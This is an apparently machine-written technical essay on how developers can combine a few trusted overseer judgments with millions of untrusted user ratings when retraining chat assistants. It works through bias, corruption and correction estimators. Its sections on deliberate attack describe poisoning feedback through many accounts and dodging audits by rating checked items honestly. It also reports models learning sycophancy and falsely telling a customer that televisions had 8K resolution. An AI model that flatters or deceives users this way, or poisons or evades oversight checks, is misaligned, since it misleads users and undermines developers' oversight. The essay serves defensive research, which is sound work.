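# Combining a small amount of trusted oversight with large volumes of untrusted user feedback

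## The problem and how it is stated

Companies often keep training chat assistants after release, and the underlying model can then learn from two sources of human judgment. An overseer, such as an expert or a trained reviewer, carefully checks a small number of replies. Users, whom nobody vets, give far more feedback by tapping a thumb or a heart, picking one of two replies, or writing a correction. Some of them misread the reply, some reward flattery, and a few may want to damage the system. The problem is how to combine the two sources so that the model benefits from the volume of user feedback without learning its errors, and how many of the overseer's judgments that requires.

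"Trusted signal" here means labels, ratings or examples that the overseer has checked and that count as correct, apart from ordinary noise. "User feedback" means ratings, reactions and corrections from people nobody has vetted. The "target" is what the overseer would reward if it had time to judge everything.

### A running case

Imagine an assistant that its developer updates every week. In that week users leave a million ratings, and the overseer judges a thousand replies.

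Real systems resemble parts of this picture. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic retrained their models roughly weekly and had each new version rated by crowdworkers, not customers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used a million replies from a live chatbot, each labelled by whether the user had left a heart. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, who make the coding tool Cursor, describe shipping a new version of their model as often as every five hours. Trusted oversight is also scarce in practice. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) is motivated by tasks that only a small group of people can judge well, or where fully evaluating one output takes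 prohibitively long.

Six symbols describe the case. Other writers use other letters, and many write α for h.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the running case |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of trusted judgments | 1,000 a week |
| m | number of pieces of user feedback, far larger than n | 1,000,000 a week |
| w | weight on user feedback: its share of the training objective, with 1 − w left for the trusted signal | the developer chooses it |
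| B | bias: the gap between what users on average reward and what the overseer would reward | unknown, and more users do not shrink it |
| λ | corruption rate: the probability that something arbitrary has replaced a given piece of feedback | unknown |
| h | honest fraction: the share of user feedback that reflects the target | unknown |

### How feedback changes a model

Developers commonly train a second network first, the reward model, which reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard recipe from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Each reply has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers it to a rival is its own strength divided by the sum of both. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives

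P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training minimizes the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the comparisons in the data, so only the difference between the two scores matters. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen reply leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two points, so the comparisons that the reward model gets wrong change it most. The formula doesn't account for who made each comparison, so an untrusted user's click counts as much as a checked judgment unless the developer weights them differently.

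The developer then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. At the optimum of this penalised training, the reward of a reply equals a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The ratio is the reply's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two replies' rewards, so the prompt term cancels and each comparison can train the assistant's probabilities directly.

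Users, however, mostly rate single replies without comparing them with others. Han and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict the probability that a reply receives a heart, and used that probability as a reward. Another method, *KTO* (2024), learns directly from single labels of good or bad. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as computing a value v between 0 and 1 that rises as the trained model makes a reply more likely than the starting model did, relative to a running baseline. The loss is 1 − v for a thumbs-up and v for a thumbs-down, and the developer can give the thumbs-down more weight. If both labels have equal weight and users disagree about the same replies, the update favours the reply that the majority prefers, even if the minority rated more carefully.

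With both sources in play, the quantity to minimise is

w × (average loss on user feedback) + (1 − w) × (average loss on the trusted signal).

A developer who pools all the data implicitly sets w to m / (m + n). In the running case, w is 0.999, so the overseer's thousand judgments receive only 0.1% of the weight in the objective.

All this happens in a loop. In the periodic form that *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes, developers gather comparisons, train the model, draw new pairs of replies from it, collect judgments on those, and train again on all the data so far. Shorter periods give better results but cost more. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred models trained this way, and that the data also improved because better models gave raters better replies to choose between. The loop can also carry an error forward. If the ratings in one round favour flattery,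 the next model flatters more, and users then have fewer plain answers to prefer.

### Four faults of user feedback

Some errors in user feedback are random noise, as when people tap the wrong icon or rate in a hurry. These errors fall in both directions and cancel in a large enough sample. Suppose the developer wants to use yes-or-no ratings to estimate the share of replies that deserve approval. The standard error of the average is at most 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of ratings, which is about 0.016 for the overseer's thousand ratings and 0.0005 for the users' million. If noise were the only fault, the users' average would be about thirty times as precise as the overseer's, and the developer would not need the overseer.

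Studies disagree about how much useful signal noisy user feedback contains. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), training on feedback found in conversations raised scores on one benchmark but not on a harder one. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) attributes such results in large part to how they are measured. On real conversations, revisions made with the user's feedback resolved the complaint 16% to 27% more often than revisions made without it, but the language models acting as judges often failed to recognise the corrected reply. A developer who relies on an AI judge to decide whether user feedback helps could therefore discard useful feedback.

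Honest users can share a bias. If on average they approve replies 5 percentage points more often than the overseer would, then B = 0.05, and a million ratings give a very precise estimate that is off by about 0.05. The expected squared error is B² plus a noise term that shrinks as m grows, so extra users reduce only the noise. The overseer's small sample, with its error of 0.016, is now more accurate.

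The best-studied example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. It was the fault in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than the alternative. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), Naveed and Fain gave one model different instructions and had about 400 people discuss policy or revise emails with it. On a test in which a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the model kept 81.9% accuracy when told to put accuracy first and 59.6% with no special instruction. But participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying. They rated versions told to flatter no higher than the uninstructed one, so more flattery does not always increase approval.

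Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that unlimited data would not help. If raters on balance favour agreement with a false belief, a reward model fitted perfectly to infinitely many of their comparisons gives agreement a higher reward, and even mild training against that reward makes the language model agree more. They also used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many prompts that contained a user's mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They conjecture that the bias is strongest where the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because that person may share the misconception in it. In the running case, users nearly always rate replies to their own prompts, whereas an overseer can rate replies to prompts written by others.

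The bias B is unlikely to be one number, though. It may be large on one topic and absent on another. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that, in three preference datasets, preferred replies are only somewhat more validating on average, ties are common, and the largest margins often occur where agreement is appropriate. The bias can also take forms other than flattery. Han and colleagues noticed that their heart predictor gave lower scores to valid refusals, because users seldom reward a refusal even when it is right.

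**Ignorance of the outcome.** A user who judges sincerely and isn't swayed by flattery may still not know yet whether the advice was good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a shop in which a chatbot could see the features of three products and the customer could not. The customer asked questions, bought something or nothing, and rated the service immediately. True utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that failed the customer's requirement, and higher for a suitable product the closer its price was to the cheapest suitable one. As the chatbot was trained on these immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. In one exchange, the trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, and neither did. When raters saw a simulated outcome before rating, utility rose along with satisfaction. Another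 language model played the customers in training, and the chatbots were small, older models, so the experiment is better evidence of how immediate ratings cause this problem than of how large the problem would be in a real product. The experiment does distinguish this problem from a bias that raters share, because the same rater would answer differently after the purchase.

**Deliberate attack.** Some users choose their feedback to do harm. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack that needs only ordinary prompts and ratings and has measurable effects after hundreds of examples. An attack doesn't need many people, because m counts ratings, not people. In the running case, one person with 10,000 accounts that each leave ten ratings supplies a tenth of the million ratings. If every other rating reflects the target, h is 0.9, and the attacker can move an average of yes-or-no ratings by as much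 as 0.1. That limit depends only on the attacker's share of the ratings, so doubling m doesn't lower it if the attacker also doubles the number of accounts. Removing obvious outliers may not help either. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) points out that an adversary can create raters who behave exactly like the reliable ones, except that they shuffle which items are good.

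The symbol λ describes such damage as random, while h allows for an adversary who picks the bad items and coordinates them. If nothing else is wrong with the feedback, h is about 1 − λ. "Honest" is a technical term here, so h excludes a sincere user who rewards flattery as well as a saboteur. On a topic where nearly all users share a misconception, h may be close to zero even without an attacker.

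### Where the trusted signal can enter

The most direct way to use trusted oversight is to give it a weight of 1 − w in the loss, leaving w for user feedback. Han and colleagues fixed the weights of two reward models built on annotators' judgments at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts from users. As shares of the total, those settings put w at 0, about 0.09 and about 0.23, far below the 0.999 that pooling would give. A lower w limits how far users can pull the model, but it reduces the influence of good and bad ratings alike.

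Trusted judgments can also be used **to correct for measured bias**. The overseer judges replies that users have already rated, and the developer takes the average difference between the user ratings and the overseer's judgments as an estimate of B and subtracts it. Shapira and colleagues work out a refined version for sycophancy, which penalizes replies that agree with a false belief just enough that the trained model agrees no more often than the starting model did. To apply it, the developer must know which beliefs are false and have a reliable detector of agreement. They leave the practical test of their minimal penalty to later work. Correcting a bias that varies by topic takes many more judgments. If a thousand judgments are spread evenly over twenty topics, each topic gets fifty, and the overseer's average on a topic has a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than the bias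 of 0.05 to be removed.

Far fewer judgments are enough when the overseer uses them to choose among candidate answers. The developer produces several candidate models or estimates from the user feedback, each based on a different guess about which users to believe. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) expect the number of checked examples to grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so choosing among a thousand candidates takes about three times as many examples as choosing among ten. The method fails if none of the candidates is good.

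Finally, the trusted signal can serve **as a gate that blocks an update**. Jackson and colleagues run each new version through test suites and deploy it only if they see no significant regression. The size of the regression a gate can detect depends on n. With a thousand fresh judgments for each of two versions and approval near one half, sampling error alone can produce a difference of about four percentage points. A model that lost one point a week could pass every weekly comparison with its predecessor and be ten points worse after ten weeks. Comparing each new version with a fixed earlier one would reveal the drift.

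### What counts as a guarantee

Robust statistics, which Charikar and colleagues trace to work by John Tukey in 1960, studies estimates that remain reliable when some of the data is wildly wrong. A single bad value can move an average arbitrarily far, but the median stays within the range of the good values as long as those are in the majority. Results in this field guarantee that, with high probability, the estimate lies within a stated distance of the target, whatever the untrusted part of the data contains. This is stronger than showing that a method works well against the attacks people have tried.

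Crowdsourcing managers mixed "gold questions" with known answers into their tasks and dropped the workers who failed them. Steinhardt and colleagues note that this works poorly for open-ended tasks such as translation, which have many good answers, and that it can fail when raters collude. In their own method, the manager judges a few items after everyone else has answered and uses those judgments to find the reliable raters. In the same period, Charikar and colleagues formalized the general problem as semi-verified learning, in which a few verified examples accompany a large dataset of which only a fraction h is reliable. In AI safety, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, listed "scalable oversight" as an open problem in 2016, meaning the problem of how to train a system on goals that are too expensive to evaluate often.

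The guarantees make no assumptions about the dishonest data, but they do require conditions on the rest. At least a fraction h of the feedback must come from the target distribution. The honest data must have limited spread, or its raters must err independently of one another. The verified examples must also come from the target distribution. In the crowdsourcing method, the manager rates last so that the adversaries cannot adapt to the manager's ratings.

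Continual training makes each of these conditions harder to meet. A bias common to most users can push h towards zero. The replies that people rate change with every update, so the target distribution in March differs from the one in January. And if the developer reuses the same thousand judgments to approve successive updates, the approved models are partly those that happen to do well on those items, and the judgments gradually stop being an independent check.

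## Theory: how much weight user feedback deserves when its quality is known

If the developer knows how unreliable the user feedback is, they can calculate the weight w. The same calculation shows how many trusted labels a million ratings are worth, which is often surprisingly few. In practice, the developer seldom knows the bias or the corruption rate in advance and has to measure it with the same few trusted labels.

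### A fixed bias

The simplest learning task is to estimate one number, such as the average score that the overseer would give this week's replies. Scores are scaled so that individual judgments have a variance of 1. The overseer's n judgments scatter around the true average, and the users' m ratings scatter around the true average plus B. With squared error as the loss, the solution to the weighted objective from the previous section is w times the users' mean plus (1 − w) times the overseer's mean.

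This estimate is off by wB on average, which adds w²B² to the expected squared error. The users' mean has a variance of 1/m, which counts w² times, and the overseer's mean has a variance of 1/n, which counts (1 − w)² times. Together,

error(w) = w²(B² + 1/m) + (1 − w)²/n.

The error is smallest where its derivative is zero, which happens when w(B² + 1/m) = (1 − w)/n. Solving for w gives

w* = (1/n) / (B² + 1/m + 1/n).

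With n = 100 trusted labels and m = 1,000,000 user ratings, a bias of 0.3 in the ratings makes w* about 0.10 and the error 0.009. Trusted labels alone would give an error of 0.01, so adding the ratings reduces it by only a tenth. Pooling all the data sets w to 0.9999 and raises the error to 0.09, nine times that of trusted labels alone. With a bias of 0.05, w* rises to about 0.80 and the error falls to 0.002. Pooling then gives 0.0025, so using w* instead makes little difference.

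Putting w* back into the error formula gives

1/error = n + 1/(B² + 1/m).

Without users, the right-hand side would be n. User feedback therefore adds as much precision as 1/(B² + 1/m) further trusted labels, and no number of users can raise this above 1/B². That limit is 11 labels at a bias of 0.3 and 400 at a bias of 0.05. In the running case, a gap of five percentage points in approval equals a bias of 0.1 on this scale, because a yes-or-no rating near one half has a standard deviation of 0.5. The week's million ratings then add about as much precision as 100 trusted labels. The overseer already supplies a thousand, so w*, the weight on user feedback, is about 0.09.

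Too much weight does more harm than too little. Any w between 0 and 2w* gives a lower error than ignoring the users, but a larger w gives a higher one. Suppose the developer has 100 trusted labels, believes that the bias is 0.05, and sets w to 0.8. If the bias is really 0.3, the error is 0.058, nearly six times that of the trusted labels alone. If the developer instead sets w to 0.1 and the bias is only 0.05, the error is 0.008. This misses most of the possible gain but is still better than using the trusted labels alone.

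### From one number to a trained model

*Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) studies the same objective for whole models, usually called weighted empirical risk minimisation. "Empirical risk" means the average loss on the data. The paper uses "surrogate" for any cheap data from a distribution other than the target, and proposes a formula for how well a model trained on a mixture of real and surrogate data will do.

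The formula uses excess error, which is the test error above the lowest achievable level. Let T(n) be the excess error after training on n target examples alone, U(m) the excess error after training on m surrogate examples alone, and U(∞) the level at which more surrogate data stops helping. Then

excess error ≈ w²U(∞) + [w²(U(m) − U(∞))^(1/β) + (1 − w)²T(n)^(1/β)]^β,

where β describes how fast error falls as data grows. For a single mean, β is 1, U(∞) is B², U(m) − U(∞) is 1/m and T(n) is 1/n, which gives back the error formula above.

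To test the law, they fitted the curves for each source separately, predicted the error of mixtures, and then trained models on those mixtures, averaging ten runs. One test used IMDB film reviews as the target data, with Rotten Tomatoes reviews or Goodreads book reviews as surrogates. In another, a network learned to classify the ten kinds of image in CIFAR-10 with help from CIFAR-100, which shares no images or labels with it. A third used gene activity to predict cancer progression in 3,580 women, with 3,640 men as the surrogate group. The law predicted the error well for most combinations, including how it varied with w. With plain pooling, extra surrogate data could make a model worse.

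These tests support the arithmetic for problems well beyond estimating a single mean, but none of them involved a language model or surrogate data that someone had tampered with. Book reviews also differ from film reviews in a stable way, whereas users' errors may change as the assistant changes.

To choose w in practice, Jain and colleagues recommend trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out target data. The held-out set in the film-review test contained 10,000 reviews, ten times as many as the overseer in the running case judges in a week. Using the scaling law is less demanding, because the developer can fit it using models trained on each source alone and then use it to find the best w.

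They also report that mixing can help even when the surrogate data is unrelated to the target. In a simulated regression with 500 coefficients, they set the surrogate's true coefficients at right angles to the target's, and mixing in the surrogate data with the right weight still reduced the error. They trace this to Stein's paradox, a classical result that when estimating three or more averages at once, pulling them all towards an arbitrary point by a carefully chosen amount lowers the expected total squared error. That amount can be estimated from how far the noisy averages lie from the point, but a single average gives too little information to estimate it well.

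Stein's result applies only to the total error, so a developer who estimates approval on twenty topics could lower that total while making the estimate for medical advice less accurate.

### When the developer must estimate the bias

The natural estimate of B is the users' mean minus the overseer's mean. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, observe that for independent samples this difference has a variance of 1/n + 1/m. The bias is therefore at least as hard to estimate as the target. With 100 trusted labels the standard error is 0.1, so a developer who sees a difference of 0.1 can't tell a true bias of 0.05 from one of 0.2.

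They analyse a simple remedy, which replaces B² in the formula for w* with the square of the observed difference. The remedy moves the overseer's mean towards the users' mean by the estimated weight times the observed difference, which is never more than half the standard error of the overseer's mean. The typical error can therefore grow by at most half, and the squared error to at most 2.25 times that of trusted labels alone.

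The next table gives the expected squared error for n = 100 and m = 1,000,000, with normally distributed noise.

| Method | B = 0.05 | B = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Pooling everything | 0.0025 | 0.0900 |
| Best weight, with B known | 0.0020 | 0.0090 |
| Weight based on the estimated B | 0.0056 | 0.0124 |

Estimating B cuts the possible gain by nearly half at the smaller bias, and turns a small gain into a loss of about a quarter at the larger one. No formula removes this risk entirely, because for a single average no method beats using the trusted data alone at every level of bias.

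Oberst and colleagues simulated several methods with 1,000 samples from each source. Their simple remedy helped when the bias was below about 2/√n. Nearly all the methods did the most harm when the bias was between 3/√n and 5/√n, which is large enough to hurt but too small to detect reliably. With a thousand judgments from the overseer, that range is a gap in approval of roughly five to eight percentage points. A moderate taste for flattery among users could easily produce a gap of that size. A much larger bias would be safer, because the developer would notice it and give the users' feedback almost no weight.

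In *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021) combine a small randomised medical trial, which is trusted, with a large database of patient records, which is biased. They look for the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee. An analyst who knew the size of the bias could achieve this error by pooling the two sources when the bias is below about the trial's standard error, and using the trial alone when it is above. An analyst who doesn't know the bias can come close to the same error, up to logarithmic factors.

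Biased ratings are less useful for confidence intervals. Unless the analyst has strong prior knowledge that the bias is small, an interval that is valid for every bias can be shorter than the trial's own interval by at most a constant factor. A developer can therefore use biased ratings to improve an estimate of the assistant's quality, but can't use them in this way to prove that the estimate is much better. This matters when the developer uses the estimate to decide whether to release an update, because that decision depends on the margin of error.

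Prior knowledge of the bias B could come from earlier weeks. If B stays constant, collecting 100 trusted labels a week for ten weeks reduces the standard error of its estimate from 0.1 to about 0.03. But in a continually trained assistant, B may change with every update.

### A known corruption rate

Unlike a shared bias, corruption replaces some ratings with arbitrary values and leaves the rest intact. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) assumes that each sample has its own known probability λ of being corrupted. An adversary can see all the clean samples before choosing values for the corrupted ones. In the running example, the overseer's judgments have λ = 0 and the users' ratings all have the same higher λ.

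The optimal error, up to constant factors, is

the minimum over t of k/N(t) + t²,

where N(t) counts the samples whose corruption rate is at most t. The formula corresponds to a simple procedure: choose a cutoff t, discard every sample with a higher rate, and apply a standard robust method to the rest. The first term is the noise left after averaging N(t) samples. The second is the damage that an adversary can do with a share t of them. Raising the cutoff admits more data and reduces the noise, but it gives the adversary more to work with.

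The number k measures how much noise must be averaged away. For data within a fixed range, such as ratings, k is 1 and the error scales with the square of the range. For estimating the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian, or fitting a linear regression with d coefficients, k is d because each coordinate or coefficient adds its own noise.

With k = 1, n = 1,000 and m = 1,000,000, using only the overseer's judgments gives an error of 1/1,000, or 0.001. Including the users' ratings makes the noise negligible but adds λ² to the error. If 5% of the users' ratings are corrupt, λ² is 0.0025, and the optimal estimator can ignore all million user ratings. If 1% are corrupt, λ² is 0.0001, and including the users' ratings cuts the error about tenfold. The two errors are equal when λ² is about 0.001, at a corruption rate near 3%.

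The order of magnitude of this break-even point is more reliable than the exact figure, which can shift with the constants. If ratings run from −1 to 1, an adversary who controls a share λ of them can move a plain average by up to 2λ, which would put the break-even nearer 1.6%.

Differences in corruption rate among users also matter. Suppose 100,000 of the ratings come from long-standing accounts with a corruption rate of 1%, and 900,000 come from new accounts with a rate of 10%. Including the long-standing accounts but not the new ones gives an error of about 0.00011. Including both raises it to about 0.01, ten times the error from using the overseer alone.

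More ratings can't overcome corruption, because an adversary can make two different approval rates look the same in the data. Suppose the true rate is either 49% or 51%. The adversary can make the observed rate exactly 50% in both cases by replacing about 2% of the ratings. Even a billion ratings would then contain no information about which rate is true. The proof that the formula is optimal depends on this argument.

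It also shows how many clean labels user feedback is worth. With unlimited feedback, the noise disappears and the error is λ², which equals the error from n clean labels, k/n, when n = k/λ². If k = 1, unlimited feedback is therefore worth about 400 clean labels at a corruption rate of 5% and about 10,000 at 1%. Halving the corruption rate quadruples the value of the feedback, so a developer who already has a million ratings gains more from removing fake accounts than from collecting another million.

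User feedback is worth more relative to trusted labels when there are more coefficients to estimate. With 100 coefficients, the overseer's thousand labels give an error of 100/1,000, or 0.1. Adding user feedback with a corruption rate of 5% reduces the error to about 0.0026. The exchange rate rises to 40,000 labels, and the break-even corruption rate to above 30%. Noise in the trusted labels adds error in each of the 100 directions, whereas the adversary's total damage stays near λ² if the estimator is robust in all directions at once. Cleaning each coordinate separately would lose this advantage, because the adversary could then do damage in every one.

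A shared bias may not stay small in the same way. In d dimensions, the value of biased feedback is about d/B², where B² is now the total squared gap over all coordinates. If users are biased by the same amount in every coordinate, B² grows in proportion to d and the advantage vanishes. A developer fitting a complex reward model can therefore expect user feedback to help more when the main fault is scattered corruption than when most users prefer flattery on every topic.

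### How far the corruption result reaches

For averages of bounded data, and for Gaussian averages in few dimensions, the formula is optimal up to constants. When the number of dimensions, d, is large, Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a squared error below the formula divided by √d, and that their own method achieves the formula. With 100 dimensions, these bounds differ by a factor of ten. They think neither bound is tight for every pattern of corruption. When nearly all the feedback is corrupt and a few samples are clean, earlier methods based on list-decodable learning already do better than the formula.

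Large constants also limit the use of the Gaussian result. The proof covers only cases where the formula comes to less than about two millionths, and it bounds the error at 432,450 times the formula. In the running case, a corruption rate of 1% gives a value of 0.0001, far above that limit. The theorem shows how error grows with n, m, λ and d, but a developer couldn't use it to guarantee a particular system's error. The bounded case has much smaller constants and a fast algorithm.

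A hard cutoff may also waste information, so they derive a separate weight for each sample. The weight falls in a straight line as the corruption rate rises, and reaches zero for samples that are too dirty. With only two groups, clean labels and users with a common rate λ, the users' total weight comes to

(1/n) / (3λ² + 1/m + 1/n).

This is the formula for w* with 3λ² in place of B², so an adversary with a known budget has the same effect as a bias whose worst possible size is proportional to λ. In the running case, the users get a total weight of about 77% at a corruption rate of 1% and about 12% at 5%. The cutoff gives them no weight at 5%. With two groups, the bound improves by at most a factor of two, and the improvement was marginal in simulations with 10,000 samples. When the rates are unknown, other methods learn such weights by gradient descent.

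The guarantees need only an upper estimate of λ that is within a constant factor of the true value, and Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that past performance can often provide one. That works for a faulty sensor or a careless rater. But a hostile user can rate honestly for months to get a low estimate and then attack, so estimates based on past behaviour are least reliable for hostile users, for whom accuracy matters most.

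### Correcting the user signal

A developer who measures the users' error on replies that the overseer has also judged, and subtracts it, doesn't need to know B or λ in advance. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements. For an average, it is the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians had long used. It works equally well with user ratings in the place of predictions:

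estimate = (users' mean over all items) + (mean of overseer minus user, over the checked items).

Suppose users approve 70% of a million replies, and the overseer checks a thousand of them, chosen at random. Users approved 71% of those and the overseer approves 64%, so the correction is −7 points and the estimate for all million is 63%. The users' bias cancels, whatever its size, because it affects both user approval rates equally. The method therefore needs no assumption about how accurate users are, only that the checked replies represent the rest.

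The remaining error depends on how closely users and the overseer agree about individual replies. If both kinds of rating have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the difference between them has a variance of 2(1 − ρ). When m is very large, the estimate has a variance of 2(1 − ρ)/n, compared with 1/n for trusted labels alone. The correction therefore reduces the variance only when ρ is above 0.5. Below that it increases the variance, doubling it if the feedback is completely uninformative.

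Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this weakness by multiplying the user terms by a coefficient c:

estimate = (overseer's mean on checked items) + c × (users' mean over all items − users' mean on checked items).

Setting c to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the user feedback. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed c, since the two user means have the same expected value. Its variance is (1 − 2cρ + c²)/n, which reaches its minimum of (1 − ρ²)/n at c = ρ.

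Each check is therefore worth 1/(1 − ρ²) plain trusted labels. At a correlation of 0.8 this is 1/0.36, or about 2.8, so a thousand checks give the precision of nearly 2,800 plain labels. If users and the overseer each approve half of all replies, a correlation of 0.8 means that they agree on 90% of them. If they agree on only 75%, the correlation is 0.5 and a check is worth about 1.3 labels. Adding users raises this value only if several of them rate the same reply and the developer averages their ratings, which removes some of the individual noise.

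Weighting and correction suit different faults in user feedback. With 100 trusted labels and a correlation of 0.8, the corrected estimate has an error of 0.0036 whatever the bias. The best weighted average has an error of 0.009 at a bias of 0.3 and 0.002 at a bias of 0.05. Weighting has the lower error when the bias is below about 0.075, but only if the developer already knows the bias is that small.

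Correction also helps when the bias varies by topic. With fifty judgments on a topic, a correlation of 0.8 cuts the standard error of the topic's approval rate from about 7 percentage points to about 4, which is slightly smaller than a bias of 5 points.

### What tuning costs

The developer has to estimate c from the checked items. Angelopoulos and colleagues state that the tuned method always improves on trusted labels alone, but this holds only as the number of checks grows without limit. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the exact effect of estimating c from a finite sample. If the feedback is useless, the best c is 0, but the estimated c will be slightly off, which adds noise. For normally distributed data, this multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/(n − 1). The method reduces error only when the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2).

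With 1,000 checks, the penalty is 0.1%, and any correlation above about 0.03 is enough for tuned correction to help. With 20 checks, the penalty is about 5% and the correlation has to exceed 0.24. Tuned correction therefore carries almost no penalty for a developer with hundreds of checks, but it is risky for one who divides them among many small topics.

Using the same checks to choose c and to compute the estimate also makes the reported margin of error too narrow. In tests on protein-structure data, where predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the measurements, the intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time. Cross-fitting fixes most of this. The analyst splits the checks in half, chooses c on one half and computes the estimate on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. For useless feedback, the penalty becomes 1 + 2/(n − 2) with any distribution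 of ratings, which is still only 0.2% for a thousand checks.

Researchers already use such corrections when a language model judges other models' answers in place of people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates how often the judge labels good and bad answers correctly, and uses those rates to adjust its scores. The adjusted scores have lower variance than human evaluation alone only in some conditions, which agrees with the finding of Mani and colleagues that cheap labels help only if they are good enough. One of the paper's tests treats votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, as the ground truth. These unvetted users take the place of the overseer, so any preference for flattery they share would also appear in the "corrected" score.

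### Who may know which items are checked

The correction is valid only if the checked items are a random sample of all the items, or if the developer records how likely each item was to be chosen and adjusts for it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), for example, tests its methods by revealing between 5% and 40% of the human labels uniformly at random. Overseers often want to check the replies that look suspicious or that users have complained about. Those checks are useful for finding faults, but without the adjustment, the average error on those replies is a poor estimate of the average error elsewhere.

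Random sampling doesn't protect the estimate from hostile users who can predict which items will be drawn. Suppose attackers control a tenth of the ratings and know which replies the overseer will judge. They rate those replies honestly and lie about the rest. The overseer then finds no errors in the checked ratings, so the correction is zero, and the estimate can be off by ten percentage points despite a narrow margin of error. The developer can prevent this by drawing the sample after the ratings have closed and keeping old checked items out of later draws.

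If attackers can't tell which items will be checked, their lies appear in the sample in the same proportion as everywhere else, and the correction removes their average effect. Attackers can then only lower the correlation between user feedback and trusted labels. This shrinks the tuned coefficient, and in the worst case the estimate is roughly as precise as one from the trusted labels alone. This holds however large the bias, the corruption rate or the number of attackers.

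However, it protects an average, which a small attack may barely change. Poisoning 300 of a million ratings can be enough to change a language model measurably, but a thousand random checks have only about a one-in-four chance of including any of them. The approval rate would remain accurate to within a small fraction of a percentage point while the model learned the behavior the attacker wanted.

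The same correction can enter training directly. Angelopoulos and colleagues apply it to the loss:

(average loss on the overseer's labels) + c × (average loss on all user labels − average loss on user labels for the checked items).

For any fixed model, the expected value of this expression is the loss the model would have if the overseer had labelled every reply. The developer can therefore train on a million ratings without adopting their bias. The guarantees cover estimates such as averages and the coefficients of linear and logistic regressions, where the loss has a single minimum under suitable conditions. They don't extend to a large neural network, which could memorise a thousand checked replies. The subtracted term creates another risk, because it lowers the loss whenever the model disagrees with users on those replies.

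An assistant that learns to produce high-scoring replies will also produce more replies that the corrected score overrates, and these may have been rare when the overseer drew the sample. Each new version therefore needs fresh checks. If the developer shipped a version every five hours, as the makers of Cursor sometimes do, a thousand weekly judgments would leave about 30 for each. Even at a correlation of 0.8, each version's approval rate would then have a standard error of more than five percentage points.

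## Theory: what a few verified examples can do when most feedback is hostile

An attacker with enough accounts can supply most of the user feedback, pushing the honest fraction h below one half. No method can then identify the target from user feedback alone, but the developer can often narrow it down to a few candidates and use a handful of trusted judgments to choose among them. This reduces the need for trusted judgments most when a model has many parameters to fit, and it fails when honest users share a bias.

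### Why a short list is possible

Suppose users score replies from 0 to 10. Half of the scores scatter around 4, and the other half scatter in exactly the same way around 8. The honest users could be either half, and the data would look the same either way. Charikar and colleagues use this symmetry to show that no method can identify the right answer when h is one half. More ratings don't help, because they only show the same two groups in more detail.

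A smaller h lets the attacker make more false answers look plausible, but only up to a limit. A false answer looks as plausible as the true one only if a fraction h of the feedback supports it. If the groups supporting different answers don't overlap, the data can contain at most 1/h of them. With h = 0.3, the attacker can create two false groups beside the honest one. The developer can list the centres of all three groups, knowing that one of them is right.

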